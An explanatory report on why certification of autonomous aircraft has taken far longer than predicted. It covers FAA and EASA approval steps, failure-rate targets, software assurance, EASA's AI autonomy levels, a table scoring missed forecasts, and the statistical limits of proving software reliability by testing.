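# Why certifying autonomous aircraft took far longer than programmes predicted

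## How aircraft are approved, and what counts as autonomous

Aircraft certification is the process by which a government regulator examines a new aircraft, then the factory that builds it and the company that operates it, before it may carry the public or fly over them. An autonomous aircraft makes its own flight decisions, with no person intervening from the cockpit or the ground. Since the early 2000s, legislators, regulators and companies have set dates for such aircraft to enter service, and most of those dates have been missed. The four competing explanations are that the accepted ways of proving safety did not fit the technology, that nothing could yet replace the pilot, that the rule-makers were slow, and that the forecasts were unrealistic from the start. Judging these explanations requires some knowledge of what an approval consists of, because companies announce "approvals" at many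 stages of the process, and few of them mean that the aircraft may carry passengers.

### From application to service

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles nearly the whole approval process. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the rules and certifies designs, while national authorities issue most of the permissions to operate.

The applicant and regulator first negotiate a certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. For an airliner, nearly all of these come from Part 25 of the US regulations or its European equivalent, CS-25; smaller aeroplanes fall under Part 23 or CS-23. If a design has a feature that existing rules do not cover, the regulator writes a special condition, a requirement for that design alone. Electric aircraft that take off and land vertically (eVTOLs, the proposed air taxis) fit no established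 category. The National Aviation Authorities Network's *Roadmap for Advanced Air Mobility Aircraft Type Certification* (2025), a joint plan by the regulators of five English-speaking countries, reproduces an audit of five applications then before the FAA. Existing regulations supplied about 60 per cent of the certification basis for four of them and only about a quarter for the fifth, and the FAA had to write the rest.

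The applicant then needs a means of compliance for each requirement, which is the method it will use to show that the design meets that requirement. This may be a calculation, a laboratory test, a flight test or adherence to an industry standard. Regulators publish methods they already accept. For example, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on system failures, offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" and does not have the force of law. An applicant may propose another method but has to persuade the agency to accept it. A company without an agreed method can still build prototypes and fly them for years, but little of what it learns may count as evidence of compliance.

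Showing compliance takes the longest. The applicant runs the analyses and tests, and the regulator's engineers, or company staff acting for the regulator, check the results requirement by requirement. Once the applicant has shown compliance with every requirement, the regulator issues a type certificate, its finding that the design meets the applicable safety requirements.

A type certificate covers only an aircraft's design. To build copies, the manufacturer needs a production approval, which requires evidence that the factory can make aircraft matching the certified design. Each finished aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate. Using the aircraft commercially requires a separate operating approval for a given kind of flight, in given airspace, with a given crew. An aircraft can have a type certificate but no permission to do the job its maker designed it for. Aircraft can also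 be allowed to operate without a type certificate, as drones routinely are.

Much of the technical detail is in standards published by non-governmental bodies. Manufacturers, suppliers and regulators draft these standards together in committees run by RTCA, an American non-profit; EUROCAE, its European counterpart; and SAE International, an engineering association. RTCA and EUROCAE jointly publish the main standard for airborne software, as DO-178C and ED-12C. SAE's ARP4754 covers the development of whole aircraft and their systems. These standards are voluntary, but almost everybody uses them once a regulator accepts them as a means of compliance. EUROCAE and SAE also run a joint committee on artificial intelligence, and EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) places that committee's future standards directly beneath the agency's own planned AI rules.

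### How rare a failure must be

Section 25.1309, which governs the equipment and systems of large aeroplanes, is the most important requirement for autonomy. The FAA revised it in August 2024. Under it, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure has to be. The FAA sorts effects into five classes, and engineers assign each class a maximum average probability per flight hour and a level of rigour for any software involved.

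| Class of failure | Effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly thinner safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly thinner margins, a crew working less efficiently, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too stretched to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
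| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 distinct failure conditions that could kill, and the allowance is shared equally among them, each gets one per billion hours. The FAA's verbal equivalent is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the event to happen in the combined lives of all aeroplanes of the type. The figure is consistent with that definition, since a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulate 75 million hours, which gives an expected 0.075 events across the whole fleet.

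Designers reach such numbers through redundancy. Suppose a function has two channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same one-hour flight is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. But this calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, and the loss of a shared power supply or a single water leak can disable both. The FAA therefore treats a set of failures as one failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely.

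This arithmetic does not work for software, because two channels running the same program contain the same errors and will fail at the same moment. Programs also do not wear out at a measurable rate, and EASA notes in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that safety assessments do not assign software a reliability figure. No feasible amount of testing could demonstrate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Regulators instead rely on development assurance, which is confidence gained from a disciplined, traceable process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation.

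DO-178C applies that idea by setting more objectives for software at higher levels. Level E has none, Level D has 26, and Level A has 71, many of which must be verified by someone other than the developer. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and at the higher levels they must also trace the code back to the requirements to confirm that every part of it is needed. Tests must exercise every statement in the program at Level C, and at Level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. EASA has proposed a counterpart, called learning assurance, for functions trained on data, whose behaviour does not come from written requirements in this way.

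Smaller aircraft face less strict safety targets, on the reasoning that the public expects more of an airliner than of a private aeroplane. For the lightest single-engined piston aircraft, the FAA's ceiling for a catastrophic failure is about one in a million per hour, a thousand times the limit for airliners. Targets for small drones can be lower still because nobody is aboard, and the FAA has let some makers show reliability mainly by flying a set number of test hours without a serious failure. However, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the full one in a billion to eVTOL air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas, although these aircraft are far smaller than anything Part 25 covers.

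### Who makes the decisions

An aircraft with no pilot aboard need not be autonomous. A remotely piloted aircraft has a pilot on the ground. For example, the crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper flies it from a control station over a satellite link. An automated aircraft carries out set tasks under a person's supervision, as an airliner does when it lands itself while the pilots watch. An autonomous aircraft makes the flight decisions itself. A drone is autonomous if, after losing its radio link, it weighs its remaining battery against what is below it, picks a landing site and flies there. The five regulators of the National Aviation Authorities Network intend to certify air taxis roughly in order of increasing autonomy, from piloted designs to remotely piloted ones and then towards autonomous ones.

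EASA (2020), in the first version of its AI roadmap, called cockpit automation and AI different topics. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, from Europe's air traffic research partnership, states that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI. More complex tasks probably cannot, so the two subjects often overlap. For systems that do use machine learning, EASA has a scale based on how much authority the person keeps.

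| Level | What the system does | Example | Person's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information for a person | Predictions shown on a display | Full |
| 1B | Supports a person's choice among options | A suggested radio frequency | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, trading tasks with the person | A virtual co-pilot beside a single human pilot | Partial |
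| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person stepping in on an alert | One operator watching a fleet of drones | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | A drone that has lost its control link | None |

The large step is from level 2B to level 3A. Up to 2B, a person can intervene in every action and remains accountable for the flight. At 3A, the person can override the system only when safety requires it, so someone else must be accountable, and EASA acknowledged in 2024 that it had not yet worked out who.

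EASA has redefined the top level of its scale, 3B. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA defined 3B by decisions that a person cannot override, and expected truly autonomous products to need a further subdivision of Level 3. A year later, it defined 3B as operation with no person involved. In a paper for a conference in Kuala Lumpur in September, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0, for background processing not linked to a decision. Guidance on Level 3 arrived only in June 2026, when EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), that draft includes the idea of "delegated oversight", in which an independent system emulates the watchful human.

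### Why regulators could approve autopilots

Airliners have flown on autopilot for most of their hours for decades. The main difference from an autonomous aircraft is that a pilot can take over. If the autopilot fails in the cruise, it disconnects, an alarm sounds and the pilot flies the aircraft. The failure gives the pilot some extra work, so it falls into one of the milder severity classes, which allow a higher probability of failure and a less demanding software level.

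The method relies on the crew throughout. The FAA lists crew procedures for corrective action among its fail-safe design techniques, alongside redundancy and isolating systems from one another, and it grades failures partly by how much they add to the crew's workload. But in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, pilots did not respond to a malfunction as the designers had assumed. Congress then told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, and the FAA did so in the 2024 circular.

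Landing in thick fog is the exception, because a pilot who cannot see the runway has no time to take over in the last seconds before touchdown. The equipment for the lowest-visibility landings therefore has to keep working after a failure. The FAA has separate approval criteria for such landings, which also require suitably equipped runways and specially trained crews. Industry met that standard long ago, for a task that lasts a minute or two and follows a radio beam to a surveyed runway. Without a pilot, equipment has to keep working after a failure throughout the flight, and it must also take over the pilot's other duties, such as seeing and avoiding other aircraft.

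Autopilots can be certified partly because a pilot is on board, but also because their job is narrow enough for engineers to specify in full beforehand, as development assurance requires.

### What counts as certification

"Certifying an autonomous aircraft" here means issuing a type certificate for a design that flies its ordinary missions without a pilot, aboard or on the ground, making the flight decisions. Ground staff may monitor the aircraft and intervene when alerted, so designs corresponding to 3A count as well as those corresponding to 3B, whether or not they use machine learning. An aircraft that follows a preprogrammed route under such monitoring only just qualifies, because it has few decisions to make. Entry into service has a separate, later date because it also requires an operating approval. Many forecasts were about entry into service.

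Several things that resemble certification fall outside this definition. A drone waiver excuses one operator from a rule, such as the duty to keep the drone in sight, for flights whose risk the regulator has judged acceptable, but it includes no finding about the drone's design. A supervised demonstration, usually flown under an experimental permit with a safety pilot ready to take over, can show that an aircraft is able to fly a route by itself, but not that dangerous failures are rare enough. Type certificates for air taxis with a pilot, or for remotely piloted aircraft, are real certificates, but they cover aircraft that are not autonomous. An agreed certification basis is only a step towards a type certificate.

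Small autonomous drones with type certificates count as certified autonomous aircraft, but their certificates show only that they met the target their regulator set for them. A certificate that required a parcel drone to fly a few hundred or a few thousand hours without a serious failure is not evidence that anyone can meet a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

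## What was forecast, and what had happened by December 2026

Scoring a forecast requires three dates: when it was made, when the event was predicted to happen, and when it happened. The slip is the third date minus the second. The slip alone can mislead, because being two years late is much worse on a two-year forecast than on a twenty-year one. We therefore also use the slip ratio, which is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, both counted from the date of the forecast. A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as forecast.

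The FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which took effect in February 2012, gave the FAA until August 2014 to issue a rule for small drones and until the end of September 2015 to integrate civil drones fully into the national airspace. The FAA issued the small-drone rule in June 2016. It took 52 months instead of the 30 Congress had allowed, so the rule was 22 months late and the ratio of time taken to time allowed was 1.7. Congress allowed 43.5 months for full integration, which was still incomplete after 177.5 months, at the start of December 2026, so that ratio was already more than 4. A legal deadline is an order and only loosely a prediction, but Congress presumably thought the FAA could meet it.

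Full integration has not happened yet, and neither have most of the events in the air-taxi forecasts. Leaving these cases out would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the only misses counted would be events that eventually happened. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the full wait is unknown but is at least as long as the time already elapsed. Each therefore has a lower bound, written "more than", which rises every month until the event occurs.

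Lower bounds are easy to misread because recent forecasts have had less time to be late, two years for a 2024 date against eleven for a 2015 date. The air-taxi maker Joby scores "more than 1.4" and the small-drone rule scores 1.7, but Joby's score is still rising, so the lower figure does not show that its forecast was better. The bound is useless when the forecast date is still in the future, because it is always below 1. EASA's 2020 forecast of single-pilot airliners by 2030, for example, scores "more than 0.6". For two such forecasts, the table instead gives the slip that EASA has already conceded by moving the date.

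If a forecaster named only a year, the deadline is taken as 31 December of that year, the reading most favourable to the forecaster. Cases still open are measured up to 1 December 2026, and their bounds are rounded down.

| Who forecast | When | What | For when | Outcome | Slip in years | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Feb 2012 | Rule for small drones | Aug 2014 | Issued June 2016 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
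| US Congress | Feb 2012 | Full integration of drones into US airspace | Sept 2015 | Incomplete | More than 11.1 | More than 4 |
| Amazon | Dec 2013 | Parcel delivery by drone; no pilot aboard | Dec 2018 | Began Dec 2022 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Kitty Hawk, later Wisk | Mar 2018 | Air taxi service; no pilot aboard | Mar 2021 | Not begun | More than 5.7 | More than 2.9 |
| Uber Elevate | May 2018 | Air taxi service; pilot aboard | 2023 | Not begun | More than 2.9 | More than 1.5 |
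| EASA, from industry | Feb 2020 | First approvals of AI; pilots aboard | 2025 | None announced | More than 0.9 | More than 1.1 |
| EASA, from industry | Feb 2020 | Airliners with a single pilot | 2030 | Not yet due; moved to 2035 | 5, if 2035 holds | 1.5 |
| EASA, from industry | Feb 2020 | Autonomous airliners; no pilot aboard | 2035 | Not yet due; moved to 2050 or later | 15 or more | 1.9 or more |
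| EASA | Feb 2020 | Guidance on Level 1 AI | 2021 | Published Dec 2021 | 0 | 1.0 |
| EASA | Feb 2020 | Guidance on Level 2 AI | 2022 | Draft Feb 2023, final Mar 2024 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| EASA | Feb 2020 | Guidance on Level 3 AI | 2024 | Draft June 2026 | 1.4 to the draft | 1.3 |
| Joby | Early 2021 | Air taxi service; pilot aboard | 2024 | Not begun | More than 1.9 | More than 1.4 |
| Vertical Aerospace | June 2021 | Type certificate for an air taxi; pilot aboard | 2024 | Not issued; now aims for 2029 | More than 1.9 | More than 1.5 |
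| Daedalean | Dec 2021 or later | Approval of AI that spots other aircraft; pilot aboard | 2023 | None announced | More than 2.9 | More than 2.4 |

An average of the last column would mean very little, because these rows are far from a random sample. Amazon and Uber are in the table because people remember their forecasts, partly because those forecasts failed. An avionics supplier that promised a product for 2019 and delivered it that year got little attention. The table also misses some failures, since the forecasts of start-ups that fold tend to be lost, but the bias towards well-known misses is probably larger.

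Some of the table's rows also overlap, so it shows fewer independent failures than it has rows. Joby bought Uber's air taxi division, so those two forecasts concern much the same service. Daedalean's product was one of the candidates for EASA's first AI approval.

The best way to avoid picking only the forecasts that failed is to score every date in a set that one body published on one day, before anybody knew the outcomes. EASA's February 2020 roadmap is the closest to such a set.

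### EASA's two timetables

In that first roadmap, EASA expected the first certifications of AI that assists pilots in 2025, airliners flown by a single pilot in 2030 and autonomous airliners in 2035. It based these dates on a three-step plan it had found across the industry. Manufacturers would first give crews better assistance, then have a machine share the work as a virtual co-pilot, and finally remove the pilots. EASA noticed that drone companies wanted to go straight to the last step, but everyone it had heard from about airliners planned to take the steps in order.

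The second roadmap came out in May 2023, three years and three months after the first. It kept 2025 for the first approvals, and EASA thought they might come early. But it moved single-pilot airliners from 2030 to 2035, and autonomous operations from 2035 to 2050 or later. The expected wait for an autonomous airliner had grown from nearly 16 years when the first roadmap was published to at least 27 years when the second was.

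The fifteen-year figure depends somewhat on definitions. In 2020 EASA had a single Level 3, in which the machine worked with no human intervention during operations. By 2023 it had split the level in two, and its new chart put the first approvals of Level 3A, the supervised half, at about 2035, alongside single-pilot flight. This report still counts an airliner supervised from the ground as autonomous, and the earliest date for one hardly moved on the chart. In the accompanying text, however, EASA expected both halves of Level 3 to arrive gradually between 2035 and 2050, and full autonomy most probably after that. Fifteen years is a fair measure of the delay for aircraft with no human oversight. For supervised aircraft, the delay is between zero and fifteen years, and EASA did not specify it further.

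The dates EASA published were largely industry forecasts. EASA wrote in 2023 that the original timeline rested on "an initial forecast from the major players" in large commercial air transport, and that it had always expected to adjust it. It had already disclosed the source in 2020, when it labelled the row of dates an industry prognostic and added a footnote crediting the roadmaps of "major players" for the single-pilot and autonomous airliner dates. The 2023 dates also came from industry. EASA described 2035 for single-pilot flight as a prediction drawn from the major aviation stakeholders and "not a formal target".

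A manufacturer that cites EASA's roadmap to support its own schedule may therefore be citing the industry's own forecasts. For the same reason, the fifteen-year revision is evidence of what manufacturers believed, but much weaker evidence of what the agency's certification engineers would have forecast. EASA did not regret the early dates. It said the "aggressive" first timeline had pushed it to write guidance in time for the first applicants.

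EASA did far better on that guidance, the part of the roadmap it could deliver by itself. The Level 1 paper was due in 2021 and appeared that December. Level 2 was due in 2022. EASA published a draft in February 2023, only weeks late, and the final text in March 2024. Level 3 was due in 2024, but the second roadmap moved it to 2025. EASA released a draft in June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. That draft was about 17 months late by the first roadmap and about five months late by the second.

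A slip of roughly a year on a guidance paper is an ordinary delay, and the June text is still a draft. A paper on Level 3 AI is also much easier to produce than an aircraft, because a regulator can publish one before anyone has built a Level 3 system that works. EASA had a harder task planned for 2026, which was to finalise its guidance on Levels 1 and 2, mainly by turning it into rules. It published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and comments closed in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September the agency had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal, fitting the general rules to particular parts of aviation, had yet to come. With a few weeks of the year left, EASA looks certain to miss its 2026 date.

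Of the five dates in the 2020 roadmap that fall before the end of 2026, EASA and the industry met one and missed two. They have apparently missed the fourth, the first AI approval, and are about to miss the fifth.

EASA has not published a third roadmap to replace the missed dates. In August 2026 its web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* still carried version 2.0, next to a promise to amend the document once a year. In September EASA presented the same version to Asian and Pacific regulators as its current vision. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, describes a "consolidation phase" from 2024 to 2027, in which the agency extends its guidance and writes rules. The public forecast for pilotless airliners is therefore three and a half years old, and nobody has officially withdrawn the 2025 date for a first approval.

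### The first approval of an AI system

That approval was modest in scope, but it matters because its date should have been the one the industry was most likely to forecast correctly. It was the first date to fall due, and it concerned the easiest case, a system that advises a pilot who keeps full authority.

As late as October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, told a conference in Toulouse that the agency had a framework under which it could certify a Level 1 AI system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Three engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace also expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025, because several manufacturers and suppliers had already applied (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). Two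 likely candidates were a system that warns of a runway overrun and one that detects other aircraft (Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*).

Daedalean, a Swiss firm, was the furthest along of the companies whose progress was public. Its neural network searches camera images for other aircraft and shows them to the pilot. Daedalean's website listed plans to have traffic detection and visual landing guidance certified to software level C in 2023, followed in 2024 by an upgrade to level B that would let the system land the aircraft in an emergency. The company had applied for approval of the traffic detector in December 2021. By June 2025 it was working on one version for aeroplanes and another for helicopters, with the FAA and EASA each checking the other's findings. AIN (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four planned audits and that the target was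 the end of 2025. In January 2026 the trade magazine Aerospace Testing International reported that the aerospace company Destinus had completed a $225 million purchase of Daedalean.

There is no public sign that either regulator has approved the product, or that EASA has approved any other Level 1 system. The paper that EASA took to Kuala Lumpur in September 2026 lists its recent AI work in some detail, down to a study of professional attitudes to ethics, but mentions no approval. That same week, developers demonstrated ten systems, chosen from 50 submissions, at the agency's AI conference in Cologne. Ryan described one, a cockpit aid that helps a crew compare options but, its makers stress, leaves the decision to the pilot. He mentioned no approved system either. This is fairly weak evidence, because neither EASA's paper nor Ryan's account was meant to list approvals, and a regulator can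 approve a single piece of avionics without announcing it. But EASA had been working towards a first approval since 2018, and would probably have mentioned one in a paper about its own progress.

The closest thing to an approval came in the United States. Collins Aerospace had trained a small neural network to recommend the best cruising altitude, which normally takes much more computation. It chose this function because little could go wrong. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, and the software is classed as level D. Collins sent the FAA a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on a means of compliance. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, its usual instrument for settling a novel question on one project. Bezzecchi and colleagues rightly present this as a notable early example, but approval of the equipment itself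 is a later step. If that approval has since been granted without publicity, the table's row for first AI approvals would need changing, but only to include a function that suggests altitudes.

Daedalean's emergency landing system, a level B system trained on data, had no route to certification in Europe in 2024, however good it was. According to the same three engineers, EASA had decided that it would at first accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B.

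The missing approval also exposes a weakness in the slip ratio. EASA's 2020 forecast, which looked five years and ten months ahead, scores more than 1.1. Daedalean's 2023 forecast scores more than 2.4, and the June 2025 expectation, which looked barely seven months ahead, already scores more than 2.5. All three concern nearly the same event, yet the latest, made with the most information, scores worst. The same delay raises the ratio more for a short forecast because the denominator is smaller, so the ratio works best for comparing forecasts of similar length. The sequence does show that the date slipped even when the applicant had finished two of four audits, expected to be done by Christmas, and ought to have known its own position well.

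### Air taxis and parcel drones

Companies' forecasts are harder to score than EASA's because companies rarely publish them as a set and often revise them without saying so. The fairest starting point is an early public statement, made before delays pushed the dates back, because a company that announces a new date every year will always seem only slightly late if it is scored on the latest one.

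Uber's air taxi division, Elevate, planned to start services in 2023. Joby, a Californian manufacturer, took over the division in 2021 and aimed for 2024. Other manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and then 2026. On 1 December 2026, the trade magazine Aviation International News reported in *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) that no eVTOL had an FAA type certificate and that nobody had bought an air taxi ticket that year.

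Vertical Aerospace, a British manufacturer, said in June 2021, when it was arranging to list its shares in New York, that it expected certification in 2024. It now aims for 2029. Its slip ratio is already more than 1.5, but this is a lower bound, and the final ratio could be much higher. If Vertical obtains its certificate at the end of 2029, as it now plans, the slip will be five years and the ratio 2.4.

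All three of these aircraft carry a pilot. Uber spoke of removing the pilot eventually, but its 2023 service was to have one, and the designs that Joby and Vertical have submitted for certification are flown from a cockpit. The lack of a substitute for the pilot therefore did not cause their delays. Possible causes are new electric propulsion, incomplete rules for this category of aircraft, and money, all of which would also affect a pilotless air taxi. Air taxi forecasts are useful for judging how well the industry predicts certification, but they are poor evidence about autonomy, and articles that list them among the failures of autonomous flight are mistaken.

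Wisk is the clearest test because it has never proposed carrying a pilot. It grew out of Kitty Hawk, a start-up financed by Google's Larry Page, and now belongs to Boeing. In March 2018 The New York Times reported that Kitty Hawk hoped to have a commercial network of self-flying taxis in New Zealand in as little as three years. "As little as" makes that a best case, which should slip more often than a central estimate. By December 2026, more than five and a half years after that target, Wisk had no type certificate and therefore no commercial service.

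Amazon's forecast is the only one in the table that came true in roughly its original form. In December 2013 Jeff Bezos, then the company's chief executive, said on American television that drones might be delivering parcels to customers in four or five years, but that a great deal of work remained. Amazon began regular deliveries in December 2022, in one town in California and one in Texas. That was nine years after the forecast and four years later than his longer estimate, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was 1.8.

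But Amazon had already flown a parcel to a customer near Cambridge, in England, in a private trial in December 2016. If that flight counts as "delivering parcels", Amazon was two years ahead of Bezos's forecast, but if the phrase means a service people can order from, it was four years late. The table uses the service, as it does for the air taxis, because a company that makes a public forecast is telling people when they will be able to use the product. The choice would matter even more for a pilotless aircraft, because a single demonstration may come a decade or more before a certificate.

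Amazon's drones also had a much easier task than Wisk's air taxi, but it still took nine years. The drones weigh far less, nobody is aboard, and an operator can keep them away from busy places.

### Flying real routes without a certificate

Since July 2026 some of these aircraft have been flying real missions in the United States without type certificates. The eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP), created under an executive order of June 2025, pairs state and local governments with manufacturers and operators for these flights. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation and the FAA chose eight projects, which now span 28 states. The FAA intends to use what the teams learn when it writes rules for this class of aircraft.

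Most of the flying has had little to do with air taxis. In the first missions, in July, two electric aeroplanes built by Beta Technologies of Vermont relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Blacksburg, Virginia, to Baltimore. Both were CX300s, which take off from a runway and which Beta is certifying before its vertical-take-off version. Operators later used the same model for hospital and disaster-response missions in Texas and North Carolina, and to test deliveries of radioactive medicines in Utah. AIN reported that by the end of the year the programme's aircraft had flown routes in about a dozen states, carrying cargo but no paying passengers.

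The programme makes forecasts harder to score from here on, because a company that said "in service by 2026" can now point to an aircraft flying a real route to a hospital. By the definitions used here, the company still has neither a type certificate nor the commercial service it forecast, so these flights don't count in the table. They still show more than an air-show demonstration does, because the operators have to deal with ordinary weather and airports, and with customers who have deadlines.

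Three manufacturers are using the programme to test autonomous aircraft, but Wisk's air taxi is not among them. In late August the helicopter operator Bristow made the programme's first flights with nobody aboard, flying Elroy Air's Chaparral, a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft, on logistics demonstrations in Louisiana. The Chaparral is the only eVTOL of the three types.

The other two are versions of the Cessna Caravan, a single-engined turboprop that has hauled freight for decades. Converting an existing aeroplane avoids most of the problems that held up the air taxis, because the airframe and engine are already certified and only the automation is new. Xwing, a start-up, began one of the conversions, and Joby acquired the aircraft along with the company. In 2026 Joby flew it on a coast-to-coast tour while an operator on the ground monitored the flights. According to Joby, the safety pilot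 on board did not touch the controls during the eastbound crossing. That crossing took less than a day of flying time, which is far too little to reveal a rare failure.

Reliable Robotics flew the other Caravan at Albuquerque with a safety pilot aboard and a pilot in Mountain View, California, controlling it over a data link. It was therefore a remotely piloted aircraft with a good deal of automation. Merlin, a Boston company outside the official programme, has been flying an aircraft fitted with its own autonomy system.

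None of these programmes has yet put an aircraft into regular commercial service without a pilot. The Caravans are the more informative cases, because the usual excuses about novel airframes and batteries do not apply to them. Both still flew in 2026 with a qualified pilot in the cockpit, ready to take the controls.

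## The case that existing methods of proof did not fit

The first explanation for the missed dates is that nobody had an accepted way to get from successful flights to a finding that an autonomous aircraft is safe. In 2026, Joby's converted Caravan crossed the United States without its safety pilot touching the controls, which suggests that it could fly without one. But flight tests cannot last long enough to show that fatal failures are as rare as the rules demand, so regulators judge software mainly by how its developers wrote and checked it. Most of the accepted checks barely apply to machine learning, because it produces functions that nobody wrote line by line. If this explanation is right, some of the technology may have been good enough years before anyone could prove it.

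### How long a test would have to last

Suppose an aircraft's software fails catastrophically at a constant average rate of λ per flight hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The probability of flying T hours without a failure is then e^(−λT). A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ has to fly for long enough that software failing at exactly that rate would get through without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives:

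T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For the airliner ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹, or about three billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 1,000 years to fly that long. Nobody could change the software in that time, because the changed version would be a different program with no flying hours. If one failure occurred, the total needed for the same confidence would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

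The milder failure classes need much shorter tests. The last column of the table assumes a more realistic test programme, with 10 aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year.

| Ceiling per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Fleet of 1,000 airliners | 10 test aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (minor) | 3,000 | 9 hours | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | 5 weeks | 30 years |
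| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 30 million | 10 years | 3,000 years |
| 1 in 1 billion (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 1,000 years | 300,000 years |

Before the aircraft enters service, a manufacturer could therefore use testing to show that it meets the target for a minor failure, but not any of the other targets.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a 10-hour mission. A single copy of a system that met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Butler and Finelli also ruled out the shortcut of correcting each error as it appears and extrapolating the improving trend. For one experimental program, the trend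 reached the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those errors would have required running the program for about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a period without failures. They showed that software that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. By this rule, Joby's crossing gives even odds of about one more crossing. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion, or have some other good reason for confidence.

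Butler and Finelli found that running simulated tests faster than real time helped only with systems that receive inputs slowly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that makes one decision a day needs about 1.3 years of testing. Flight control software, which handles around ten inputs a second, still needs more than a million years. Cheap computing has since weakened this part of their argument. A thousand machines, each simulating flight at a thousand times real speed, would accumulate three billion hours in about four months.

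But those hours would be evidence only about the simulated world. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to match, statistically, what the software will meet in service. To support a one-in-a-billion claim, a simulator would have to include, at roughly the right frequency, the strange combinations of weather, traffic and broken equipment that occur about that often, and nobody has the data to build one. Simulation is still very useful for finding errors.

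### Why regulators accept evidence about process

Regulators use development assurance to get around this problem. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the current guidelines intentionally exclude failure probabilities from software approval.

Littlewood and Strigini were not convinced that this solves the problem. They thought it unreasonable to put numbers on every other source of risk and exempt software, and they calculated how little assurance a development method's good record gives. Suppose a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n attempts. An observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes out of 20, that leaves a 1 in 22 chance that the next product falls short.

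When several teams write the same program separately, they tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so their programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini cited experiments in which using several such programs did improve reliability, but by much less than independent failures would imply.

These criticisms limit the first explanation. Nobody proved before conventional flight software entered service that it would fail less than once in a billion hours, so the difference between it and learned functions is that regulators have decades of experience with airliners running on software developed in the accepted way. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that extremely reliable software exists, but said that people know this from watching many copies in use. Their example was the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly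 met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A new kind of software has no such history, and it cannot build one in safety-critical service until somebody approves it.

### Why the usual checks miss a trained network

An ordinary requirement might be that the software must sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its flaps set for landing and its wheels up. An engineer can trace this requirement to a few lines of code and read them to check whether they meet it. Tracing from the code back to the requirements is just as useful, because if nobody can connect a line to any requirement, either the requirements are incomplete or the program does something that nobody asked for.

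Structural coverage checks the tests by measuring which parts of the program they exercise. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, and if no test reaches a certain branch, they must find out why that branch exists. At the highest software level, they must also show that each condition in a decision, such as height, flaps or wheels, can change the outcome independently. This gives good grounds for believing that the program does what the requirements ask and little else, but it does not prove that the requirements are sensible.

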